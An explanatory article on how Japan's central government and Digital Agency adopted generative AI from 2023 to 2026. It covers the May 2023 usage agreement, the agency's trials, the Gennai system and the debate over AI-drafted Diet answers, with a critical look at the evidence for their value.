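# Masanori Kusunoki on generative AI in Japan's central government

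## Kusunoki's role and the government's first rules on ChatGPT

Masanori Kusunoki (楠正憲) is a Japanese technologist who worked for private technology companies before becoming a senior official at the Digital Agency. The agency has led Japan's digital reform since September 2021 and builds the systems that ministries share. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code in response to a written request, became a practical matter for the ministries in early 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. By May, politicians had argued over whether it should help write ministers' replies to parliament, and the ministries had agreed on joint rules for using it at work.

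Kusunoki comes from Kumamoto Prefecture and studied economics at Kanagawa University. According to Nippon.com's profile *Kusunoki Masanori*, he worked at Internet Research Institute, Microsoft and Yahoo Japan, and in 2017 became chief technology officer at Japan Digital Design, a technology company in the MUFG banking group. The profile lists his specialty as blockchain, a way of keeping one shared ledger across many computers. He headed the Japanese committee that contributes to international blockchain standards.

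He was already advising government while he held the company job. The same profile lists him as an executive advisor to the government's chief information officer. In April 2020 Tokyo reappointed him as one of ten outside advisers on growth strategy and the use of IT, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *成長戦略及びICT利活用推進に関するアドバイザー* (2020). Most of the ten came from technology firms and industry associations.

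It is less clear how long he stayed at the Digital Agency. The agency's *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026), the minutes of an AI advisory board meeting on 10 March 2026, lists two other directors-general as present but not Kusunoki. This is weak evidence that he had left, since a director-general with other duties would have had no reason to attend.

Outside his official work, Kusunoki has written a blog, 雑種路線でいこう (roughly, "Let's go the mongrel way"), and posted on X. His personal writing matters because agency documents are evidence of what the agency did, but not necessarily of his own views. A senior official may have argued for a document, argued against it or never seen it.

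### What the software does with a question

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the software takes a passage, computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, and compares the result with the fragment that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that fragment slightly more probable. When answering a question, the model uses the same computation but has no text to compare the result with. It produces a fragment, adds it to the question, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

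Nothing in that procedure checks the answer against the facts. A false sentence can be as probable as a true one, particularly on subjects where the training text was thin or muddled, and it comes out in the same confident prose. A fluent statement by a model that is false or has no source is usually called a hallucination. Taro Kono, Japan's digital minister at the time, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he was prime minister, according to the South China Morning Post's *He's the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*. Kono had lost a run-off to Fumio Kishida two years earlier. One plausible explanation is that his name appeared near mentions of the prime minister's office often enough in the training text to make the wrong answer likely. Newer systems make fewer such errors, but officials still plan for them. The secretariat told the advisory board in March 2026 that the risk does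 not fall to zero and that a human check is essential.

Secrecy is a separate problem that better answers would not solve. When an official types a draft policy into a public chatbot, the text goes to a company's computers, often abroad. The company may store it and, depending on its terms, may use it to train later models. The ministry cannot inspect what happens to the text, and if it simply accepted the company's standard terms, it has not negotiated any protections. For this reason, Yokosuka, a city south of Tokyo that began a ChatGPT trial on 20 April 2023, chose settings that stop outside parties from reusing what staff enter, and also forbade staff to enter confidential or personal information.

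Japan's central government grades information at three levels of confidentiality, from level 1, the least sensitive, to level 3, the most sensitive. Level 2 covers material that is not for general release but does not need the strictest protection. Much ordinary office paperwork falls into this level, so a chatbot's usefulness to officials depends on whether they can use it with level 2 material. If they can use it only with level 1 material, it can help them polish a press release but is not much help with the internal memos used to prepare it.

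### The argument in spring 2023

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party was enthusiastic about AI early. Its *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), a draft white paper dated 30 March, opens by declaring a new era of AI and treats LLMs as a possible trigger for economic growth. One outside expert consulted for the paper expected effects on almost all existing white-collar work, and another compared the technology to the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. Ministry work is white-collar almost by definition, so the party could hardly leave government out.

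The public argument, though, came to focus narrowly on using ChatGPT for Diet answers, the replies that officials draft for ministers to give to questions in parliament. In March an opposition member, Kazuma Nakatani, had ChatGPT write a question to Prime Minister Kishida and an answer to it. He read both out in committee, compared ChatGPT's answer with Kishida's, and preferred ChatGPT's. In April the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, suggested that ChatGPT could help with Diet answers.

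Nishimura had retreated somewhat by the end of the month. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage* (2023) contrasts his promotion of active use on 11 April with his more cautious statement on 21 April that AI could be a powerful supplement, but "it is the job of humans to come up with the final answers." These positions are compatible, since an official can let a model write the first draft and still take responsibility for the final version. The second statement leaves out how much of the draft the official has to change, or even read closely, before the answer counts as a human's.

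Others objected to the whole idea. Shinji Hirai, the governor of Tottori Prefecture, blocked ChatGPT on office computers and said that if machine-generated words become policy and answers to the assembly, "we'll have abandoned democracy." Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor at Keio University, warned that AI could in effect take over legislative power. Both objections would apply even if the model made no mistakes. Hirai, for example, wanted staff to gather information for themselves.

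The agriculture ministry had a more routine plan to use ChatGPT to revise the manual for its online services. An official there counted thousands of revisions a year, including minor ones. A public manual contains few secrets and nobody considers it democratic deliberation, so most of the concerns in the April debate don't apply to it. The remaining risk is an error that misdirects an applicant. Local governments differed just as widely in their plans. Fujioka, a city in Gunma Prefecture, planned to test ChatGPT on policy drafting and on answers to council members, which Tottori had ruled out.

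### The May 2023 agreement

On 8 May 2023 the ministries adopted joint rules on using ChatGPT and similar services at work (the May 2023 agreement). *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A*, a set of questions and answers written to help the ministries apply them, best shows how the rules worked in practice. It is itself a level 2 document, marked for government staff only.

The rules acknowledged that generative AI has no clear definition. They described it as AI that learns from data and produces new, original and realistic output, and gave as examples ChatGPT for text, Stable Diffusion for images and DeepL for translation. They excluded software that can output only numbers such as forecasts, sorts documents into preset categories, only extracts parts of an existing text, or controls machinery such as factory robots. The rules therefore covered a program that summarises a document in new words,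 but not one that picks out the names in it. DeepL's inclusion also meant that they applied to much more than chatbots.

Being inside the definition did not by itself trigger a report. The test was whether a use created a risk peculiar to generative AI, and the drafters explained it through cases:

- A ministry that uses AI to write a document it will publish under its own name must report, because the document has to be reliable. The ministries might also need to explain to the public how they used the AI and what they did to check the text.
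- Noise cancelling in a video call needs no report. It might technically contain generative AI, and the user would have no way of knowing, but it carries none of the special risks.
- A search engine with AI features depends on the feature. Microsoft's Bing had a chat function behind a tab at the time, and using that tab at work required a report.
- A contractor that tries out generative AI on its own systems, separately from the government job, does not have to report. Civil servants who use it for their work do, before they start.

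Officials had to report using one tab of the Bing website but not another, and the rule relied on each official noticing the difference.

When the ministry had to report depended on how it got the service. If the service came on standard terms that users accept as they stand, as when someone signs up for ChatGPT, the ministry had to report before using it at work. If the ministry was considering an individual contract or some other arrangement, it had to report earlier, while still weighing the plan. Earlier reporting gave the centre a chance to comment on a system before a ministry had bought it.

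Ministries sent their reports to the AI Strategy Team, a cross-ministry group whose secretariat was split between the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency. A ministry had to name the service and its provider, the task, the confidentiality of the information involved, the period of use, the range of users, and the person with authority to approve the request. It also had to explain how it would handle the special risks of generative AI and any security concerns. To save work, it could send the forms it had already completed for internal approval, and the secretariat would ask for more if those lacked detail. Reports were due by noon every Friday, and the secretariat compiled them and took them to the team the following week.

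Approval therefore had two layers, and the ministry's own approval mattered more. Each ministry had an approving official under the government's common cybersecurity standards, which applied whether or not a use had to be reported. The AI Strategy Team then received the report and gave its consent "as necessary," a phrase the rules did not define. The ministry's internal approval could come before or after the report. In ordinary operation, this looks more like a register than a licensing system, though the team could call a ministry in to explain itself. A register was close to the stated purpose of finding out what ministries were doing with generative AI while the international debate on privacy, copyright and regulation was still developing.

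The Q&A does not list the information that staff must keep out of prompts, so ministries had to consult the common standards and the agreement. A later template for ministries' usage rules explicitly prohibits staff from entering confidential information in prompts. At the March 2026 meeting, Kawasaki, the parliamentary vice-minister for digital affairs, suggested that the systems themselves might have to enforce this, since people could not be expected to apply every rule manually.

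The rules also covered public bodies under a ministry's supervision if the common standards applied to them. These bodies did not need to report each use separately if it matched what the parent ministry was already doing. If only the subordinate body used the tool, it was supposed to ask. The drafters expected to loosen the reporting duty over time by naming types of use that no longer needed an individual report.

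The team had no immediate plan to publish the reports and left that decision to each ministry. It might name the ministries that had reported, after checking with them. Although the scheme was meant to build common knowledge, the ministry that filed a case also decided whether to share it with other ministries, so one preparing its first trial could not simply look up how another had done it.

It is not known whether Kusunoki had any part in the rules. The Q&A lists a counsellor named Nozaki and four colleagues as the Digital Agency's contacts, but not Kusunoki. This is weak evidence that he was not involved, because weekly filings go to working-level staff rather than to the top of an agency. However, no statement by him about the agreement has been found, and his senior post at one of the bodies that ran the scheme does not show that he wrote it.

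While the rules were still unsettled, Naoya Osugi, one of the agency's data specialists, taught a hands-on class on 26 June 2023 in connecting office tasks to OpenAI's models. In *ChatGPTを業務に組み込むためのハンズオン*, Osugi (2023) advised that nobody can know what an idea is worth until they have built and tested it.

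## The Digital Agency's trials of 2023 and 2024, and Kusunoki's account of them

Between June 2023 and February 2025, the Digital Agency taught officials to build small tools with OpenAI's models, reportedly bought a year of Microsoft's service, and ran two rounds of tests. No public comment by Kusunoki on these activities is known. The available accounts of the tasks, examples and lessons come from the agency and its staff.

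### The June 2023 class

Osugi's class followed a morning session in which officials had suggested uses for generative AI. To show why those ideas needed testing, Osugi cited a handbook on A/B testing, which means giving two groups of users different versions of a product and comparing the results. The handbook quotes a former Microsoft vice-president who said that only a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve. A director at Slack warned teams that run experiments to expect to throw away 70% of their work. But people also underrate good ideas. In another case from the handbook, they took months to act on a simple change worth $100 million a year.

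If people misjudge ideas in both directions, a committee will approve some useless ones and reject some valuable ones, and longer discussion won't help much. Osugi advised building a rough version quickly, on the grounds that people learn more from one call to the model than from a hundred meetings. This seems right, but the figures come from software companies, which can compare versions across huge numbers of users and often have an obvious measure of success, such as revenue. A ministry that builds a tool for a dozen people has neither, so it can build the tool and still not know whether it was worth building.

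The officials worked with GPT through its API, which lets one program send requests to another. The ChatGPT website is a finished product, whereas someone using the API decides what instructions go to the model with the user's question and what happens to the answer. The agency had prepared a web page that worked as a plain chatbot, and an official with no programming experience could turn it into a different tool by rewriting the instructions in Notepad. The page also showed the cost of each request, which was $0.000074 for one short reply in the demonstration.

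The page ran on Microsoft's cloud, and the agency stored all inputs and outputs. It could therefore check whether anyone had sent confidential material and, in the worst case, match the record against network logs to identify the sender. This implies that level 2 information was not allowed in June 2023.

Two of the live demonstrations showed how much the model's answers depended on the wording of the request. Osugi got ten suggestions by asking for as many as possible, but twenty by asking for that number. The model also gave the wrong remainder for 2025 divided by 7, then the right one (2) after Osugi told it to think step by step. This instruction helps because the model writes out intermediate results, which become part of the text it uses to predict the final answer. Both behaviours are quirks of 2023 models, and newer ones usually work through such a calculation without being told to.

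Osugi's more lasting advice was about choosing tasks. Small changes in the input could change the output in ways nobody could fully control, so officials should look for work that tolerates some variation. They should also find out early whether the model managed a task sometimes, mostly or almost always, since that might decide whether the tool was suitable for the whole public or only for a few staff. Osugi warned that some examples in circulation showed only the good results from a task that worked some of the time. Where ordinary software could do the job, it was steadier, faster and cheaper. For instance, GPT might extract the workplace address from a job advertisement, and a conventional program could then split it into postcode, prefecture and municipality.

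### A worked example from the agency

The agency's AI team had built a tool that answered questions about My Number, the identification number Japan assigns to each resident. The sample question was about the difference between two kinds of work defined by law: public bodies using the numbers to process their own cases, and employers and others handling the numbers for paperwork they have to submit.

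The team could not rely on GPT's training alone, because its training data ended in September 2021 and it sometimes repeated misconceptions that were common online. So they put the relevant material into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request, which made the task resemble reading comprehension. They chose the official article-by-article commentary over the bare statute because the commentary also explains how the law works in practice.

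The commentary was much too long. GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, could handle about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and output combined, and Japanese text often breaks into more tokens than it has characters. GPT-4 could handle 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the version, but cost 15 to 30 times as much. Translating the commentary into English would have saved tokens but led to stilted answers and wrong technical terms. The team instead had GPT summarise the commentary item by item. It cut one passage, on what counts as an "administrative organ", from 508 characters to 204.

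Summarising each item separately let the tool cite the article it had relied on and made omissions easier for a person to spot. The program added an instruction to every question to cite the article. An expert then tested the tool by asking it for a 1,000-character explainer, ten likely questions with answers, and a comprehension quiz, and by entering inquiries the office had received. Wherever a response looked wrong, the team corrected the material and tried again. Osugi considered the expert indispensable because the AI would not outperform one.

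The published slides show how to check the tool's answer to the sample question but do not include the answer itself. Osugi acknowledged that the summary may leave out something important. If it omits an exception, the model will answer as though the exception did not exist and still cite the correct article. An official would catch this only by going back to the full commentary. The tool's performance was also doubtful without GPT-4, but using GPT-4 made it slow and expensive. Osugi thought technical progress might greatly relax the length limits, which it has since done.

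Two other samples had problems that came from the paperwork itself. One labelled administrative procedures by the life event they related to, and did badly with the label ご不幸 (literally "misfortune", a polite way to refer to a death in the family) when it was given no definition. The other turned descriptions of procedures into lists of steps, but the descriptions often omitted items that the application form required, so the team had to supply the form as well. A better model might have understood the euphemism, but any model would have needed a source that included the missing requirements.

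### Microsoft's service and the drafting of Diet answers

That summer the government planned a larger purchase, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Writing National Assembly Response with ChatGPT*, which relied on reports in the Mainichi Shimbun and Nikkei. It would use Microsoft's ChatGPT-based service for one year, for which the Digital Agency paid 300 million yen. From the autumn, officials were to use the service to draft Diet answers, prepare meeting minutes and help analyse government statistics. The Digital Agency and the economy ministry were considering adopting it quickly.

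Microsoft was to run the service from dedicated facilities in Japan, and had expanded its data centres in Tokyo and Osaka. The arrangement addressed part of the secrecy problem because the text would stay in the country and the government would have its own contract. The ruling party had pushed for the deal, and its members had met Microsoft executives in April, when politicians were arguing over Diet answers.

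The outcome of the plan for Diet answers is much less clear. Harada (2024) pointed out in *Applying Generative AI to Drafting of Governmental Answers for Debate* that the government had still not disclosed any outcome. Harada, a former diplomat who had handled North Korean affairs from January 2003 to March 2005, independently tested a system that combined gpt-3.5-turbo with a searchable database of Diet minutes. The system drafted answers to questions that Diet members had asked about North Korea in those years, and Harada compared the drafts with the government's actual answers.

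One of the measures was BERTScore, which automatically compares two texts. It converts each word fragment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, pairs it with the closest fragment in the other text, and averages the similarities. Identical texts score 1, and the drafts stayed below 0.7. These scores are hard to interpret alone, because two competent officials would also word an answer differently. A high score would also have been weak evidence of quality, since one slightly too strong word can make a diplomatic answer wrong. In the human evaluation, which is more informative, the drafts clearly lacked the nuances that such answers need.

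The test can't establish Harada's claim that the failure was partly due to the typical structure of generative AI, because it used gpt-3.5-turbo, which was a cheap model even then. Osugi's class had recommended trying GPT-4 whenever the cheaper model fell short, before asking whether the prompt was bad or the task too hard. North Korea is also one of the subjects on which Diet answers have the least room for error. The test is decent evidence that a 2023 model could not draft sensitive diplomatic answers unaided, but weak evidence about routine answers or later models.

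By August 2026 the agency was offering officials help with an earlier stage of the work. The Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026) presents an application that finds past questions and answers for officials preparing a draft. It is meant to help because officials often have to reword a keyword search several times to find the right exchange.

### The tests of fiscal 2023

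The agency also tried AI on legislative paperwork. A government team working out how to digitise the drafting and checking of laws had AI on its agenda on 12 May 2023. On 27 October, the agency's digital legislation staff gave a working group an interim report on their experiments.

The broader test ran from December 2023 to March 2024 and included some staff from central ministries, including the Digital Agency, and some from local governments. According to the Digital Agency's *In fiscal 2023, we conducted a technology validation for the appropriate use*, the test had two parts. In one, officials used a chat application with a choice of several LLMs to try to improve their own work. In the other, the agency tested specific uses one by one. The agency wanted to learn how officials should use generative AI, which services it could improve, and how large the gains were likely to be.

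According to its December 2023 project sheet for a generative AI test environment, the agency was also looking for areas where early adoption could make a large difference, and would have applications built where necessary. The sheet gives no planned end date and lists Mori, a counsellor in the strategy and organisation group, as the official responsible.

The agency's summary of the test gives no figures for use, accuracy or time saved. The questionnaire results and the reports on individual uses are in a long document that the agency updated on 17 May 2024. A three-part series on the agency's technical blog, 行政での生成AI利活用検証から見えた10の学び, presents ten lessons from the test.

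The agency also published some of its raw material. One file, meant for readers who already knew how to use an LLM, lists prompts that the contractor's help desk had posted during the trial. Another contains test cases for a tool that, like the one in the My Number example, answers questions from a particular document. The Digital Agency released these cases with as little editing as possible because, after four months of trials, it was still considering how to design such tests and how much testing was enough. It is hard to say how many correct answers would justify relying on such a tool for the next question.

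### The test of fiscal 2024

The following year's programme began much as the 2023 class had, with sessions in which staff suggested uses and built prototypes. A test among the agency's own staff started in June 2024. The agency wanted to know how far staff would take up generative AI of their own accord if they had the latest models and could enter level 2 information, and how much difference expert help would make. The main results, from the Digital Agency's *In fiscal 2024, we conducted technical verification and environmental improvements*, were as follows:

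- As of February 2025, an average of 134 people used the system each week, and the average number of requests to the models was 1,877.
- Staff had created 85 applications in total.
- In a survey of 117 users, 12 had built an application for their own use, and 8 of those had shared it with their team.
- Among the teams that received expert support, 70% had a tool in operation or scheduled to be.

If the figure for requests is also weekly, users averaged about 14 requests a week, or roughly three per working day. That suggests regular but fairly light use, perhaps lighter than it looks, because a single task can take several requests. The Digital Agency thought that its events and the wider range of permitted information had sped up the growth in use. This is plausible, particularly for level 2 information, but the agency introduced both alongside newer models and had no comparison group, so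 the numbers do not show how much each contributed.

Osugi's class was based on the assumption that officials could learn to do their own trial and error. The survey shows that some clearly could, but only about a tenth of the people surveyed had built anything. All the people surveyed already used the system, so the share among all staff was probably lower. Teams that worked with an expert did much better, though part of that gap may come from selection, if the agency supported teams that already had a promising task and the time to work on it.

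The 70% also can't be compared with the one-third success rate that Osugi had quoted. Microsoft counted an idea as a success when it improved a measure, while the agency counted a team as a success when its tool was running or about to run. A tool can run without saving any time, so by the standard of the 2023 class, the value of most of these tools was still unknown.

The first obstacle on the agency's list was that staff did not feel a need for generative AI. Others were a lack of time and people to work on it, and gaps in knowledge and in the system's functions. The agency's remedies were allowing the use of level 2 information, improving the functions, and providing training and expert support. None of these directly gives officials a reason to use the software, although allowing level 2 information may come close, because officials who can use a chatbot only on public text may reasonably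 conclude that they do not need one. The agency kept that remedy in Gennai, its later system for the whole government, which accepts information up to level 2, subject to each ministry's rules, according to the Gennai team.

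## Kusunoki's reasons for and against wider use, and the record of 2025 and 2026

Kusunoki was still at the Digital Agency while it prepared to extend Gennai to the rest of government. The agency's *第2回先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026) lists a Director-General Kusunoki among the attendees at the AI advisory board's meeting on 13 January 2026. The list for the meeting eight weeks later omits him. The January agenda covered the ministries' reports on their own systems, the agency's work on Gennai and a plan to revise the rules for buying and using generative AI.

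He was therefore well placed to know the programme, but his own reasons for or against wider use have not been found. He may well have given some on his blog, on X or at an event. Without them, only the agency's arguments can be tested.

### The agency's case for using AI

The Digital Agency's main argument is that Japan's ageing, shrinking population will leave fewer people to run public services. In its May slides, *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), the agency argued that services can keep their quality only if government rethinks how officials work, what procedures they follow and how it organises them.

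That is a good argument for saving labour. It supports generative AI only if the software saves officials more time than they spend writing requests and checking and correcting the answers. A ministry can also save labour by abolishing a form. The agency seems to partly accept this point. In *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026), its 3 June list of requests to ministries, it called redesigning work processes essential to getting value from shared systems, including its AI services.

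Under the June requests, a ministry should also organize the data in its existing systems before ordering a new one, because useful generative AI depends on well-organized data, and should plan security before the design starts. It should do this when an old system comes up for renewal. The agency doubted that the office running a single project could do this work alone, and wanted each ministry's central project office to help from the planning stage.

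The 2023 trials support the point about data, since no model could list a requirement that the agency's descriptions of procedures left out. But officials across government began to get Gennai in May 2026, a month before these requests and while the agency was still building the supporting data systems. This timing matters little for an official who wants a letter reworded, but much more for one who wants answers drawn from a ministry's files.

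The agency has other aims besides saving labour. In August 2026 the Gennai team listed four purposes:

- improving officials' daily work and freeing them for more creative tasks;
- giving officials enough experience of AI to lead its adoption in the industries they oversee;
- showing the public what trustworthy AI is good for, and where its problems lie;
- helping Japan's own AI industry grow.

Government could achieve most of the last three without saving officials any time. A contract with a Japanese developer helps that developer even if few officials prefer its model. This makes it harder to say what would count as failure. There is also political pressure for more use. According to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026), Prime Minister Takaichi gave seven instructions on AI on 19 December 2025, and the first was to make thorough use of Gennai. Takaichi wanted more than 100,000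 officials to have access from May 2026.

### What the usage figures measure

The agency built Gennai itself and opened it to all its staff in May 2025. It offered a chat function and specialised tools, such as ones for searching past Diet answers and researching laws. The Digital Agency's *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025) reports that about 950 of roughly 1,200 staff used the system in the first three months, for a total of more than 65,000 uses, or about 70 each.

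That is about five uses a week per person, or one per working day, and about 5,000 uses a week in total. The previous year's test had 1,877 requests. If both totals are weekly and the agency counted "uses" and "requests" the same way, activity had grown to more than two and a half times its earlier level. The averages per person are not comparable, because the 950 people include anyone who tried Gennai even once in three months, while the earlier average covered only people active in a given week.

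These are good figures for a voluntary office tool, and strong evidence that officials had some interest in it. But a use that saves an hour counts the same as one that produces a useless draft. The agency also surveyed its staff, which is useful for finding out which functions they like, but people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. To measure that, the agency would have to time similar tasks with and without Gennai and count the errors left in the finished work.

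Figures for the whole government are even less detailed. A Digital Agency survey found that about 90% of government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, with no reported risk incidents, according to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026). The Digital Agency published the survey on the day of the board meeting that Kusunoki attended. An agency with one small trial would count the same in the 90% figure as one where everybody uses a chatbot. The absence of reported incidents is mildly reassuring, particularly about large leaks. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because an official who spots a false sentence in a draft will probably delete it without filing a report, and errors that officials miss also go unreported.

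In May 2026 the agency began opening Gennai to about 180,000 officials in all ministries, well above the prime minister's figure. *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI" targeting 180,000 Employees* describes this as a pilot for fiscal 2026. By August the system had more than 40 applications. The 180,000 officials have access to Gennai but may not all use it regularly. Applying the Digital Agency's own 80% take-up to them would be a mistake, because staff at an agency that promotes digital tools are probably unusually willing to use them.

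### The 2025 guideline

The government's rules on generative AI changed as Gennai started. On 27 May 2025 a cross-government executive board approved a guideline on buying and using the technology, which the Digital Agency had written with the economy and internal affairs ministries. Its stated aim was to promote AI use while managing the risks.

The May 2023 agreement had mostly been a way for ministries to report what they were doing. The guideline is a binding standard for government information systems. It covers planning, purchase, development, operation, everyday use, and the response to incidents specific to generative AI. It also provides for chief AI officers and a government-wide expert advisory board, and treats high-risk generative AI as a separate category.

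A named officer gives the centre somebody to ask about a system. This is an improvement on the 2023 rules, which relied on individual officials to notice what they had to report. A chief AI officer can make sure that a drafting tool has suitable security and that staff know its limits, but cannot read every letter written with it, so the official who sends the letter still has to answer for what is in it.

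The separate category for high-risk uses makes sense for the same reason. The same model can suggest a meeting title or help decide whether somebody receives a benefit, and the harm from a wrong answer depends much more on the task than on the model.

The government began revising the guideline within a year. The board took up a plan for the revision in January 2026 and a full draft in March. The Digital Agency's list of the March papers includes a draft reference sheet on intellectual property and draft notes on writing terms of use for AI systems that serve the public, both of which the agency kept unpublished. Systems that serve the public raise a harder problem than Gennai does. When an official uses a chatbot, somebody can catch a false answer before it reaches a citizen, but a citizen who asks a government chatbot directly may have no way to tell that the answer is false. Terms of use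 can only warn citizens of that risk.

### Confidential text and foreign models

Each ministry sets its own rules for entering level 2 information in Gennai, so officials in different ministries may face different limits on the same kind of memo. According to Digital Today, the system runs on a closed, government-only network, which reduces the risk that documents leak. The closed network does less to control access within government. If a tool can search a ministry's files, the ministry still has to decide which staff may see which answers.

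The Digital Agency built Gennai in-house, which gave it control over the screens, the applications and the instructions sent to the model, but it still relied on other companies for the model. In the survey of September 2025, about a tenth of the organisations using generative AI had systems adapted to particular administrative tasks or to searching data, and the rest used general-purpose models from Amazon and Anthropic, both American companies. In October 2025, The Japan Times reported, the agency agreed to give its staff tools based on models from OpenAI, a third American supplier, and considered developing an application for administrative work jointly with the company. Other ministries could follow from fiscal 2026, once the systems were secure enough.

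Having several suppliers lets the Digital Agency switch if one raises its prices or withdraws a model, but it does not help much if the worry is dependence on the United States. To address this, the agency also tried Japanese models. In *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, it called such models essential because they suit Japanese vocabulary, expressions and cultural values. In its May 2026 slides, it gave a different reason, to secure Japan's autonomy in AI.

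The agency planned a test that bears on the first reason. According to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026), the agency would run three Japanese models on a Japanese company's cloud and compare them with Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova in several rounds between September and November. In these blind comparisons, people would judge two answers without knowing which model wrote which, so national loyalty or a famous name wouldn't affect the verdict. The judges could still prefer a well-written false answer to a clumsy true one unless they also checked the facts.

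Even if Claude wrote better Japanese prose than every domestic model in such a test, the government might still want a domestic one for the sake of autonomy, as insurance against losing access. It would then have to decide how much quality to give up in everyday work for that insurance. Keeping a domestic model ready for emergencies, while staff use whichever model is best, might sacrifice less quality than making everybody use the domestic one.

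### Tools that officials build themselves

On 20 October 2026 the agency began to let officials build and run AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal instead of returning a single answer. Akinai (2026) reported in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始* that ministries would receive a conversational version, Agent Chat, in stages from that day. A personal development space for each official, 源内工房 (Gennai workshop), was due by about December. The agency published safety rules, called the Gennai standard, alongside these tools.

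The agency had explained in May why it wanted this. Experienced officials know many things that are in no manual, such as which office to consult first or which attachment applicants usually forget. The agency wanted them to write this knowledge down, without programming, as "skills" that an agent can follow, and to pass the skills from one person to a team and then across the ministries. In its slides, the agency described every member of staff becoming a creator of AI.

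The idea fits the labour argument well, because ageing workers take their knowledge with them when they retire. The low share of users who built their own applications in the fiscal 2024 test gives some reason to doubt "every". Easier tools will probably raise that share, though not among staff who feel no need for generative AI. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If an official writes a skill around a rule that later changes, every office that copied it will keep applying the old rule until somebody updates it.

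The internal affairs ministry was taking a more centralised approach. Its September slides, *国の行政機関におけるAI利活用の信頼性確保に向けて* (2026), describe tools for chores that all ministries share and that fall heavily on younger staff, including an application for answering questions with high accuracy. The Digital Agency builds the prototypes, while the ministry's administrative management bureau chooses the tasks, reorganises the work around them, tests the tools with users and distributes them. This approach loses some of the local knowledge that the skills are meant to capture, but it makes someone clearly responsible for checking that a tool works before thousands of people rely on it.

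### Diet answers

Answers to Diet questions are the hardest test of the agency's case, because officials often draft them late at night and a minister then delivers them on the record. Diet members submit their questions in advance, according to Apolitical, and the answers must be accurate and consistent.

An editorial on 31 May 2026 criticised the government's plan to use Gennai for this work, and Digital Minister Matsumoto responded at a press conference on 2 June. According to SendTech Times' *Japan’s Gennai AI Push Tests Public-Sector Guardrails For Diet Answers*, Matsumoto said that Gennai can find the relevant government schemes and earlier answers, and that staff revise its output and check the facts before anything reaches the minister. Ministers and officials remain accountable for the final reply.

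Mizuho Umemura, a member of the opposition party Sanseito, later raised the issue in the Diet, asking how much AI had contributed to the reply the minister was about to give. Umemura also warned that answers written with AI should not become formulaic. Digital Today reported that the minister found it difficult to put a number on AI's share of the work, but said that staff had drafted that day's answer with Gennai and checked its facts before the minister reviewed and approved it.

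Formally, this changes little, because ministers have long read out words that officials drafted, and they answer for those words whoever or whatever produced the first version. But it does change what the official knows. An official who writes a reply from the files knows why each sentence is there and what it leaves out. If the draft arrives finished, the official has to work that out from the text, and a missing exception is much harder to notice than a wrong date. This is the strongest part of the objection that Governor Hirai of Tottori raised in 2023, when he wanted staff to gather information for themselves, and fact-checking only partly answers it.

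Gennai's search results are easier to check than its drafts. When it finds an earlier answer, an official can open the record and see whether the minister gave it, but when it writes a new paragraph, the official has to trace every claim to a source. The search function may therefore offer much of the benefit with less risk, at least for questions that resemble old ones.

Neither minister's account deals with Umemura's worry about formulaic language. A system that drafts from past replies will tend to repeat them. Some of that repetition is deliberate, because rewording a policy invites questions about whether the policy has changed. Officials also wrote stiff, careful replies long before they had AI. The risk is that officials who are given an easy first draft won't consider whether the question deserves a new answer.

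Two measures would have been more useful to Umemura than the share of a reply that AI wrote: how long officials took from receiving the question to getting the minister's approval, with and without Gennai, and how often a ministry had to correct the answer afterwards. The AI-written share doesn't show how well a reply was checked, because an official could keep nearly every word of a good draft after checking it properly, or rewrite half of a bad one and leave the error in. Checking is the step most likely to suffer when the draft arrives at midnight and the committee meets in the morning. If the agency counted only the hours saved, it could count time lost from checking as a gain in efficiency.
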